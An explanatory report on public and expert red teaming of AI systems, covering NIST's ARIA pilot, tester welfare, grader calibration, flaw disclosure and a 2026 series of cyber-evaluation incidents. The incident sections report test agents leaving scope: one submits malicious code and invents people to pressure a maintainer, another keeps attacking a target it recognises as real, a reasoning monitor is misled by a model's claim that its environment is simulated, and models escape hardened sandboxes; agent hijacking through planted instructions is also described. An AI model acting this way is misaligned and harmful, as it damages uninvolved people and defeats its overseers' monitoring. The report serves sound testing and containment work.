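Participants attacked three language models in a "capture-the-flag" contest, in which players score by getting a forbidden result. They tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, a meal planner suggest food the user couldn't eat, and a travel adviser invent places or routes. NIST reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot as a whole.

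*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* (NIST, 2025) explains that these tasks stood in for more serious dangers. The plot twist represented private or dangerous information, the unsuitable meal represented the risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias, and the imaginary landmark represented confident false statements. An application also failed if it withheld something it was supposed to provide, so it couldn't pass by refusing everything.

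Harmless stand-ins for dangerous requests, such as asking a model to give away the end of a series, let hundreds of strangers attack AI models without seeing anything dangerous or disturbing. But a model that gives away the ending won't necessarily explain how to make a weapon, because developers work much harder to prevent models from giving weapon instructions.

After each task, the red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort the task took. They also reported whether a success was obvious and whether anything harmful had appeared outside the scenario. That last question is worth copying, since a contest with fixed targets otherwise gives people no reason to report unexpected harms.

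Seven annotators then labelled 508 conversations. Asked whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times. They could not decide the other 111 times, or 15 percent of the total, even on subjects as mild as recipes and spoilers. In a smaller set of "calibrated" labels, they found 49 violations and 218 non-violations. Both sets of figures also include tests with fixed prompts and with ordinary users, so neither is a success rate for the red teamers.

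NIST combined the labels and questionnaires into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published three examples:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel adviser | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, but the kinds of test can be loosely compared within each application. The travel adviser was the only application that scored worse in red teaming than in the other kinds of test. The television guide scored worst with ordinary users, whose ratings were harsher than the annotators'. People asking about a series they want to watch may know better than annotators what would spoil it for them.

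The meal planner's high score came from only eight prepared prompts, including one about a nut allergy and one asking for burgers "the more raw, the better", so a few bad answers could have raised it a lot. Even so, an organiser who relied on red teaming alone would have underestimated the risk of two of the three applications.

Mark Przybocki of NIST told GovCIO Media that human testers can reveal effects nobody knew about. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning these evaluations, so organisers should not have to design one from scratch.

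### The unpublished results from CAMLIS

Humane Intelligence recruited testers for its second exercise from the 30 highest scorers in the first. The recruits met in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. Kennedy and colleagues don't name the American government partner, but The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes the event as part of NIST's ARIA programme.

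Four developers had applied to have their systems tested. The targets included Meta's Llama model, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's generator of video avatars and a security product from Robust Intelligence. Over two days, the testers worked in two teams and tried to make the systems behave badly in six categories taken from NIST's list of generative AI risks. They also had to judge whether those categories were useful for red teaming.

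The Decoder reports that about 40 researchers took part over the two days and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. That is fewer than two per person per day. Kennedy and colleagues mention only the pool of 30, so the figure of 40 may include other people at the event. The total doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many were variations on the same trick.

NIST never published the report, reportedly for political reasons. In *unofficial publication* (2025), one participant confirms that the testers had written up the vulnerabilities and attacks. The post notes that the date was January 2025, when the American administration changed, but draws no explicit conclusion.

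The event did benefit the people who went. In *Red Teaming 2*, the same participant describes collaborating with the other testers and meeting officials and engineers from several AI developers. The companies presumably learned about flaws in their systems too. But other developers and the public missed most of the value of the work, including the testers' opinion of NIST's risk categories.

### Singapore's multilingual challenge

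Humane Intelligence worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority on the third exercise in late 2024. Participants from nine countries, some in person and some online, looked for cultural bias in language models across nine languages. Partner institutes developed a method that other countries can reuse to find harms that depend on local context.

According to Kennedy and colleagues, the challenge supplied data for new benchmarks and identified problems that Singapore's government is now following up on. They don't name the models or give the number of participants, the scoring rule or the success rates, so readers can't tell from the paper how much worse the models behaved in one language than in another.

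The governments' joint multilingual exercise produced better figures, but it used fixed prompts, and its local speakers mostly judged the models' answers. In Singapore's challenge, local speakers attacked the models themselves, so they could raise stereotypes or insults that no foreign organiser would have listed. Fluent speakers may have no experience of attacking AI systems, so an organiser with a small budget could pair each of them with an experienced red teamer.

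### A competition with 1.8 million attacks

Cash prizes can attract far more attempts than any of these exercises did. In 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public competition to attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 of them, or roughly 3 percent, succeeded.

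The number of distinct weaknesses is more useful to a developer than the number of successful attacks, and usually much smaller. This exercise had at most 968 combinations of agent and scenario (22 × 44), so each had more than 60 successes on average. Many of those attacks must have exploited weaknesses that somebody had already found.

### What selection, prizes and time limits do

None of these exercises gave experts, a crowd and local speakers the same model under the same rules, so we can't tell which group finds the most problems. The groups do seem to be good at different things. Specialists can judge whether an answer would help someone do something dangerous. A large crowd can show how easily people without special knowledge get past the safeguards, and local speakers can notice when a harmless-looking answer is offensive or wrong where they live.

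Crowds may be less reliable at recognising their own successes. In the ARIA pilot, annotators' labels on the red-team conversations gave risk scores of about 3.5 to 3.8, compared with 2.2 to 3.3 from the red teamers' own questionnaires. The two scores used different questions, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is still a good reason to have somebody else check the transcripts.

How organisers choose testers also affects what the testers find. The organisers of the CAMLIS exercise selected from roughly the top 7 percent of the ARIA participants. Kennedy and colleagues say this still produced a team from many backgrounds. But someone skilled at extracting spoilers may not recognise dangerous medical advice. An organiser with 30 places could give 20 to the highest scorers and keep 10 for people whose languages, jobs or disabilities aren't represented among the first 20.

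Open enrolment is biased toward people with free time and an interest in AI. Some companies instead look for testers among their customers. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) quotes a red teamer who said his company finds particularly aggressive "high-quality users" and places them among its professional testers.

Prizes for each successful attack encourage people to pick the weakest target and repeat whatever works. An organiser can instead pay only for the first report of each distinct flaw, but then testers have a reason to hide useful discoveries from one another, which would have prevented the collaboration at CAMLIS. Prizes for teams are a compromise. A separate prize for an unfamiliar kind of harm would also give testers a reason to avoid targets that many others are already attacking.

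Testers at short events tend to rely on tricks they already know. METR's researcher needed weeks inside Anthropic to find flaws in how the company monitors its agents, which would have been impossible in a conference weekend. Organisers can check whether a time limit mattered by recording when testers find each new flaw. If testers find as many in the last hour as in the first, the search stopped too early.

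An exercise can also succeed without finding many flaws. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between public oversight of what red teams find and public participation in the testing. Participation can teach people how AI systems fail and bring a community's own concerns into the test. The CAMLIS exercise let a small group participate, but it provided very little oversight because no report was published. Organisers should decide beforehand whether they are promising oversight or participation.

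### What machines can take over

In automated red teaming, a program writes attacks, sends them to the target and scores the answers. The program is often another language model, which can use its failed attacks to improve the next one. Once set up, it can try thousands of rewordings with little further effort, combine them with different languages and settings, and repeat every known attack each time the developer changes the model. People find this work tedious and do it inconsistently.

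Ren and colleagues describe a red teamer who needed a lot of convincing misinformation to test a model but could find very little, so he used ChatGPT to rewrite one good example in many ways. His colleagues adopted the method, and the red team, which had been the weaker side in the company's exercises, began to lead them.

Eleven of the 15 people Ren and colleagues interviewed had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them, mainly because the tools were inaccurate or didn't fit the job. Models have improved greatly since those interviews, so the complaints about accuracy may be out of date.

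*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives newer evidence about judgement, from METR's tests of public models on tasks relevant to AI research. When the models had to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet their performance was still improving exponentially on tasks where software can check the answer.

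The judges worked for METR, and usefulness is partly a matter of taste, but taste alone is unlikely to explain a score of zero. The result doesn't show that AI is bad at red teaming, because attacks often have outcomes that software can check, such as whether an agent sent money to the wrong account, and AI is likely to be strong at such attacks. It is probably weaker at deciding which harms are worth testing for, or whether a strange conversation with a lonely user is a sign of something serious.

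This suggests having people invent new attacks and use automated tools to explore variations. One university researcher in the interview study wanted specialists in each field to write the first examples and principles for an automated tool to learn from. A developer that skipped this step would test thoroughly for harms it already knew about but could miss others.

### Calibrating an automated grader

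A program that makes 10,000 attacks gets back 10,000 answers, far more than a small team can read. Organisers therefore use an automated grader and have people check enough of its grades to estimate how often it is wrong.

Suppose the grader marks 1,200 of the 10,000 answers as harmful. Human reviewers take a random sample of 200 from those 1,200 and agree that 140 are harmful, or 70 percent. They also read a random 300 of the 8,800 answers that the grader passed, and find six harmful ones, or 2 percent. The estimated number of harmful answers is then:

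- Among those the grader marked: 1,200 × 70% = 840
- Among those the grader passed: 8,800 × 2% = 176
- Total: 1,016, or about 10 percent of all answers

The grader missed about one harmful answer in six and wrongly flagged some harmless ones. Its figure of 12 percent was close only because these mistakes partly cancelled out. The reviewers learned which figure to publish by reading 500 answers instead of 10,000.

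The second sample is the weak point because it contained only six harmful answers out of 300. The true share could easily be anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.3 percent, so the grader could have missed between 65 and 380 harmful answers. Extra human time is therefore better spent on answers the grader passed, even though nearly all of them will be harmless and dull to read.

Reviewers should sample each language and each model separately, and repeat the check after a major change to the model. At least two people should read each sampled answer, because the ARIA annotators were often undecided. If people can't agree on what counts as harmful, the organisers need a clearer rule, since more careful sampling won't fix the grader.

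### The people who do the work

Automation also depends on people who have already read a lot of harmful material. One tester told Ren and colleagues that labelling this material is exhausting. He called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because people do the labelling to train tools that might one day do it for them.

Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China. They used the first two interviews to improve their questions and the other 15 for the main study. The participants were 26 years old on average, more than half had under a year's experience, and only two were women. The researchers recruited them through social networks and personal referrals, so the study can show what happens in some organisations but not how common it is, in China or elsewhere.

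The red teams were usually small and had little authority. In one government project, six junior testers faced a defending team of 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most organisations brought in red teamers after building the product, when a serious finding would be expensive to fix.

That timing put pressure on the testers. On the fifth day of one exercise, a manager hinted that they should let the defenders win to avoid trouble. Another team tested weather prediction software. Its leaders liked the disaster reports the team invented and thought of using them to promote the product on social media. Then the team paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data. When the leaders understood how serious the flaw was, they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

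Other testers had too narrow a task. One expert received a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant firm in its industry, because regulators would be unlikely to single it out. A company with that attitude could learn very little from red teaming, even with excellent testers.

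At one company, men reportedly did most of the checking of AI-generated pornography at first. After some of them objected or left, managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered more stable and less likely to quit. This account comes mainly from one tester, one of the two women in the study, but it is a specific and believable description of how a bad practice can develop without anyone announcing a policy.

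Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support, and testers relied on one another. One said that employees had to take responsibility for their own mental health. The strain seemed worst for people who labelled graphic images and video.

These conditions harm testers and make their testing worse. Testers who are exhausted or have been told to go easy will probably find fewer flaws. Those who resign take scarce skills with them. The field can't fill its vacancies, so looking after current testers may be the cheapest way to add capacity.

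A workshop at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, brought together red-teaming practitioners from universities, companies and nonprofits to discuss how to expand testing without neglecting testers' well-being. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) sets out two tasks: to agree on goals and principles for humane red teaming, and to plan practical aids, such as libraries of test scenarios, suggested roles for red teamers and ways to calibrate automated tools against human expertise. The paper is an agenda and reports no outcomes, but it treats scale and well-being as one problem, which most of the public exercises did not.

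### Pay, exposure, credit and support

Organisers who hire testers should pay them by the hour, including time spent on training, failed attacks and writing up results. At the $100 an hour that many of GPT-4's testers received, 30 people working 20 hours each would cost $60,000. Organisers can add a bonus for important new flaws. If prizes are the only payment, most participants will work for nothing, and people who can't afford that will stay away. A voluntary event open to the public is reasonable when the tasks are short and harmless, as in the ARIA pilot.

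Training can be brief. Ren and colleagues cite research in which prompt templates helped people without red-teaming experience perform better, so organisers can recruit nurses or teachers for their professional knowledge without first training them as security experts.

Before they start, testers should choose which kinds of disturbing material they are willing to see. They need to be able to change their minds without losing pay or having to explain why. Managers should record who receives which tasks. The shift of pornography checks to women happened gradually, and a simple table might have made it obvious. An hour or two of graphic material a day is a cautious starting limit. Software can group nearly identical images so that a person sees one instead of 50.

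Members of the public shouldn't see the worst material. Organisers can give them stand-ins like NIST's and reserve the real material for paid testers who have agreed to see it. Organisers then have to report whether each result came from the real material or a stand-in, since success against a stand-in is weaker evidence.

Support for testers should include counselling during working hours with someone who doesn't report to their manager, and it should continue for a while after the project ends. Even a small company can arrange this. In the interview study, one developer testing an AI therapy product had counsellors follow up with users who showed signs of distress, because those users were helping with the test. The same arrangement could cover staff. Participants in an international online event need a contact who speaks their language and is available during their waking hours.

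Red teamers also need someone outside the product team to turn to when a manager asks them to let the defenders win. Otherwise the most junior staff have to choose between reporting what they found and keeping their jobs.

Crediting testers takes almost no effort. Testers should be able to have their names on the report or stay anonymous, and to describe their work to future employers in terms agreed beforehand. The CAMLIS testers helped write a report that was not published. An organiser can reduce that risk by setting a publication date in the original agreement and allowing participants to publish the non-sensitive findings themselves if the report is not out by then.

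## Preventing tests from harming outsiders

Testing can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. An AI agent told to break into a pretend company may break into a real one if it can reach the internet. Splitting the work between organisations makes this harder to prevent. When one supplies the model and another builds the environment where it runs, each can easily assume that the other has checked whether the agent can reach the internet.

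This happened at two outside testers in 2026, and both cases came to light that summer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had turned on internet access deliberately, and the contractor Irregular had left it on by mistake, so a stronger sandbox would not have helped either of them. The Hugging Face attack, by contrast, was an escape from OpenAI's own sandbox. ComplexDiscovery warns against treating all these cases as repeats of the same escape.

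### The institute's test

On 25 July, AISI began a test in which AI agents tried to break into simulated computer networks. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had internet access so that they could download tools and work more like human attackers. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

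In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs. That rate is hard to interpret because the runs influenced one another. Agents left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found them. OpenAI reports that its model reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, so a problem in one company's test spread to another's.

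AISI noticed the problem on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour, but nobody had been watching the test live. AISI told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August, and both published accounts the next day.

AISI had named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it gave them no rules for using the open internet. It had not thought models trained to behave well would need such rules. It had also set up some tasks wrongly, which led agents to conclude that they could succeed only by going out of bounds. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and it admits that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough.

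### The contractor that four companies shared

Irregular tests unreleased models for several AI companies. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's environment had a live connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies.

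For one exercise, Irregular's engineers invented a company name that turned out to match a real website. Models from more than one developer found the site and broke in. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it before the library's own security software removed it about an hour later.

Anthropic dated the earliest of its three incidents to April. In August, it discovered a fourth from January. Google's Gemini reached systems at three companies in May, and a Meta model changed a website's database in early July, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Some of Irregular's tests therefore had an open internet connection for about six months before anyone noticed.

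The incidents were easy to miss because they were rare. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts them at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also full of intended attacks, which makes a harmful one harder to spot. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006. A company that checked a random 5 percent of those transcripts would have had about a 74 percent chance of missing all six. Checking before each test whether the machines could reach a public website would have taken much less work and been more likely to succeed.

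Time pressure probably contributed. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can involve thousands of simulations. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said staff had not configured the isolation controls for these tests and that Irregular corrected the problem the same day. A shared supplier can repeat one mistake for every customer, but once someone reports the mistake, the supplier can fix it for all of them at once.

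### How slowly the news travelled

Anthropic started its review on Thursday 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by Friday. On Monday it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three victims, but could reach only two. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so they had spent the weekend not knowing they needed to change passwords. Irregular told OpenAI about the incidents on Wednesday 29 July, five days after Anthropic identified them.

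The public learned of the incidents later. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, and OpenAI and Meta followed in the first week of August. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Google confirmed its case only in September, although Irregular says it told the developers in late July. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular refused on 7 August to say whether the fault had affected other clients.

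Irregular says it timed its own account to follow its customers' statements. A contractor would normally show its customers that courtesy, but here it delayed the account from the firm with the best view of all the cases.

### Where the accounts disagree

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models. In September, it partly withdrew that view, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked them and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but it still believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

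Irregular maintains that the matching-name case shows nothing notable about any particular model. Constantin's article supports a similar reading, that one misconfigured environment is a supplier management problem. Irregular deserves some credit for accepting blame, but a contractor has an obvious reason not to tell its customers that their models behaved badly.

AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled what happened, and calls the behaviour new and potentially deceptive. It is less convincing when it presents the episode as a success in uncovering such behaviour "in a controlled evaluation", because a test is not controlled if its agents send harmful files to strangers.

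Irregular and Anthropic also differ on how many test scenarios were involved. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, while Anthropic describes a different one for each of its first three incidents. Irregular may mean only the scenario that several customers had in common. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, and could resolve the discrepancy.

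Both explanations seem right. The models could not have harmed anyone without a connection, and their behaviour determined how far they went once they had one. One of Anthropic's research models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, whereas Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and carried on. The connection matters more to someone planning a test, who can close it but can't retrain the model.

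### What a joint test agreement should settle

The company and the tester should agree on the following points in writing before the model runs. The last column shows what happened in 2026 when these points were missing or unclear.

| Term | What to agree beforehand | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised targets | The systems the agent may attack, a rule against touching anything else, and a fresh check that no invented name matches a real one | Models attacked a real website that shared a pretend company's name |
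| Internet access | Off by default, with a named person to approve exceptions; both parties test the connection before the start | Anthropic told its models they were offline when they were not |
| Credentials | Keys that expire quickly, stay outside the test environment and can be cancelled by either party | One company's model used a token left behind by another's |
| Monitoring | Live checks on the agent's actions and network traffic, by someone who knows the permitted scope | AISI's general monitoring raised the alarm three days into the test |
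| Stop conditions | Events that end a run automatically, and the people on both sides who can end it | Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real |
| Notice | Who tells the model's developer, the victims and the tester's other customers, and how soon | OpenAI heard from AISI after six days |
| Damage | Who compensates a victim first, who bears the final cost, and what insurance each party holds | The companies did not answer questions about legal action |

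Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends giving the model an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling it that it has no access. If that claim is wrong, the model has false information and no rule to follow.

But a rule alone is weak protection. Anthropic built a simulated hacking task that agents could solve only by leaving the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The models might behave better on systems they recognised as real, since this task was a simulation and the newer models described it as one before doing harm. Even so, these rates are too high for testers to depend on a model's restraint. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November, also warns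 against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

Monitoring has to cover more than the model's reasoning. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old transcripts, one that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. The live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

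A tester could reasonably call the model's developer within a few hours of stopping a test, and warn victims and other customers who use the same environment within a day. AISI had good reason to take longer over its full findings, because it had 122 runs to review. But a first warning needs only a sentence or two, and the tester can correct it later. The confidentiality clause must allow these warnings, or a contractor that finds a fault in one customer's test may need that customer's permission before warning others. Irregular itself now wants organisations to agree in advance on how they will share transcripts and other evidence.

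### Who pays for the damage

Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any victims were considering legal action and whether police had contacted the companies about possible computer misuse offences. None of the four answered. Anthropic has written that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which commits it to repairing its processes but not to compensating anyone.

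Lawyers could argue at length over which company was to blame. Irregular left the connection open, but Anthropic told the models something false about it and had reduced their safeguards for the test. Neither company checked the set-up properly. A small business whose database a model has copied can't be expected to work out which company was more careless.

One workable arrangement is for the model's developer to pay the victim promptly and then recover the money from the tester if the tester's mistake caused the damage. The developer usually has more money, and it agreed to lower the safeguards. The tester would still have a financial reason to be careful. A contract between the developer and the tester can divide the costs, but it can't take away a victim's legal claims.

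European regulators may decide some of these questions first. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, protection for outsiders will have to come mostly from contracts.

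### What the organisations have changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents, and had resumed them by 31 August under new conditions. It has asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following practices:

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox, with no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
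- The tester first has the model try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- The tester confirms that the task has a permitted solution, because agents often look for another way when it doesn't.
- The prompt sets out the targets, permitted actions and network limits.
- A live monitor alerts a human and ends the run if the model leaves the agreed scope.

These conditions match most of the table's technical terms, but the published list doesn't cover deadlines for notice or payment for damage.

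AISI also paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI resumed most testing around the end of September.

Irregular has expanded its manual review of what models do and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Semafor reports that Irregular has also cut off all internet access for the models it tests. It promised a white paper on safe testing but had not announced a publication date by 3 November.

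OpenAI's promised review of its terms with outside testers also covers how partners report incidents, but its most detailed changes concern its own research. If its monitors raise a serious alert, staff must show within 30 minutes that it is false or pause the activity, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a move to offline environments. The company then had its strongest models attack these environments, and the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet, so even carefully sealed environments need monitoring.

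### What tighter containment costs

A model tested without internet access may look less dangerous than it is, because real attackers can use search engines and freely available hacking tools. Irregular used this argument to defend controlled access, so its later decision to cut off access entirely was a substantial concession.

Testers can recover much of the lost realism. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, and it could have provided copies inside the test network or allowed connections only to approved sites. It already used such controls in other evaluations. These controls work less well for studying whether a model would choose to do harm. If the environment is obviously artificial, the model may treat its victims as fictional, and testers then can't tell what it would do to real ones.

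Monitoring is also harder for small groups than for large ones. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. A university group that spends $50,000 on model use might therefore need another $10,000 for similar monitoring, which a grant could perhaps cover. Staffing is harder, because answering every alert within 30 minutes requires someone to be available 168 hours a week, which takes more than four full-time people. A small group could run its tests only during working hours, but the tests would then take several times as long.

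A large organisation could instead host the environment and let small testers bring their own tasks. The model's developer would be a poor host because testers need to keep their tasks private from it. A government institute would be better, although the Irregular case shows the danger of many tests depending on one set-up. The host would need an outside team to attack its environment regularly, and every tester should still check the connection before starting.

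Most red teaming doesn't need these precautions. Someone who prompts a public chatbot to see whether it gives bad medical advice is very unlikely to break into anyone's database. Anthropic's conditions apply to cyber evaluations that partners run with reduced safeguards, not to customers using models with normal protections. Other companies should make a similar distinction, so that a university group studying bias doesn't have to meet rules written for autonomous hacking agents.

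## Reporting flaws and protecting those who find them

A student who gets a public chatbot to give dangerous medical advice is unlikely to have hurt anyone by testing it, but has to decide whom to tell about the flaw. Invited testers already have a contact at the company and usually a promise that it won't close their accounts, but uninvited testers often have neither.

### How CAISI reported the ChatGPT Agent flaws

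In July 2025, specialists from CAISI, the American government's testing centre, attacked ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. OpenAI had given them early access, so they understood how the product worked before they attacked the released version. They found two new vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), these could in some circumstances have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

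CAISI first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to attackers because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. If CAISI had stopped at its first assessment, OpenAI might reasonably have given the repair a low priority.

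It probably also helped that the two vulnerabilities were conventional software faults. Engineers can correct these in code, which breaks the chain even if the model can still be hijacked.

The UK AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its classifiers, the programs that screen messages. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute attacked each improved version. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans accounts so the institute could keep testing. By the end, the institute could still find universal attacks, but developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished.

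This is OpenAI's own account, and the company did not say whether CAISI retested the repair. But it shows how quickly engineers can act on a report when they already know the tester.

### What an uninvited tester lacks

Someone who finds a flaw first has to work out where to report it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents in *FLARE-AI* (2026), drawn from companies, security organisations and public databases. Many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and some people post their jailbreaks on social media instead.

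Flaw reports have no common format either. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while one from MITRE, an American nonprofit that tracks attacks on AI systems, had 53. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version and how the person had accessed it. Someone can use Claude on Anthropic's website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product, and a flaw may exist in only one of these. For these details, most forms had only a field for the model's name or an open text box. Only three of the 12 reporting systems accepted anonymous reports.

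AI researchers also haven't agreed on how long someone who finds a flaw should wait before publishing it. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told a workshop in October 2024 that professional software testers have rules about whom to tell and when. When he found flaws in AI systems, he wrote a paper and posted it online, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

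Uninvited testers also risk losing their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended people doing public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who had found what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost hundreds of dollars.

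Fear of a ban affects what people study. Some researchers choose milder attacks or test text instead of more disturbing images, and they share sensitive findings only with close contacts. These observations come from informal conversations among people who went ahead with their research, so they leave out anyone who gave up the idea.

### Why one report can concern many companies

An attack that works on one company's model often works on another's. Developers train their models on overlapping data with similar methods, so the models can have the same weaknesses. A single model also reaches the public through many products, so every business that has built on it may need to know about a flaw.

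Someone who finds a flaw currently has to report it, in most cases, to each affected developer and business. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A weakness in five models that 20 businesses use could therefore require 25 reports, on many different forms.

A coordination centre could take over this work. The best-known one for software is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. After checking a report, such a centre would identify the developers and businesses likely to have the problem, send them the details privately and arrange a common publication date. It couldn't inspect the code of closed models to see who is affected, but it could ask each developer to run the finder's test prompts and report how often they worked.

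A neutral centre might also ease worries about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Companies that each deal with the centre have less need to exchange information directly. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed American bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate joint work on AI security.

### How far the comparison with software goes

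Software companies and security researchers have spent about three decades developing coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the company privately, the company prepares a patch, and the two publish the details on an agreed date. A public numbering system lets everyone refer to a flaw by the same number, and users can check whether they have the patched version.

Much of this works for AI products because they are partly ordinary software. Lauren McIlvenny, a director at CERT, told the 2024 workshop that about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems would disappear if developers followed secure development practices. It works less well when the problem is the model's own behaviour.

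Developers cannot trace a model's bad advice to a line of code, so they have to retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions or add a filter. Any of these may block the reported prompt but leave similar ones working, or make the model refuse harmless questions. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) therefore recommends that companies track each finding until they have verified that the repair caused no new problems. Outsiders find repairs hard to check because companies often change hosted models without telling users which version they are using.

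Checking a repair is even harder when the flaw appears only some of the time. Suppose an attack works half the time, as CAISI's did, and a repair cuts that to 5 percent. If a tester then tries the attack ten times, there is about a 60 percent chance that every attempt will fail, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the flaw is gone.

People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Lawyers have filed court documents citing cases that ChatGPT and Google's Bard had invented. No attacker was involved, and developers already knew that chatbots make things up. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) asks whether such harm is the expected result of a known failure rate or a deeper problem that the developer should disclose. The paper defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope, so the developer first has to state that purpose and scope.

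### A trial at DEF CON

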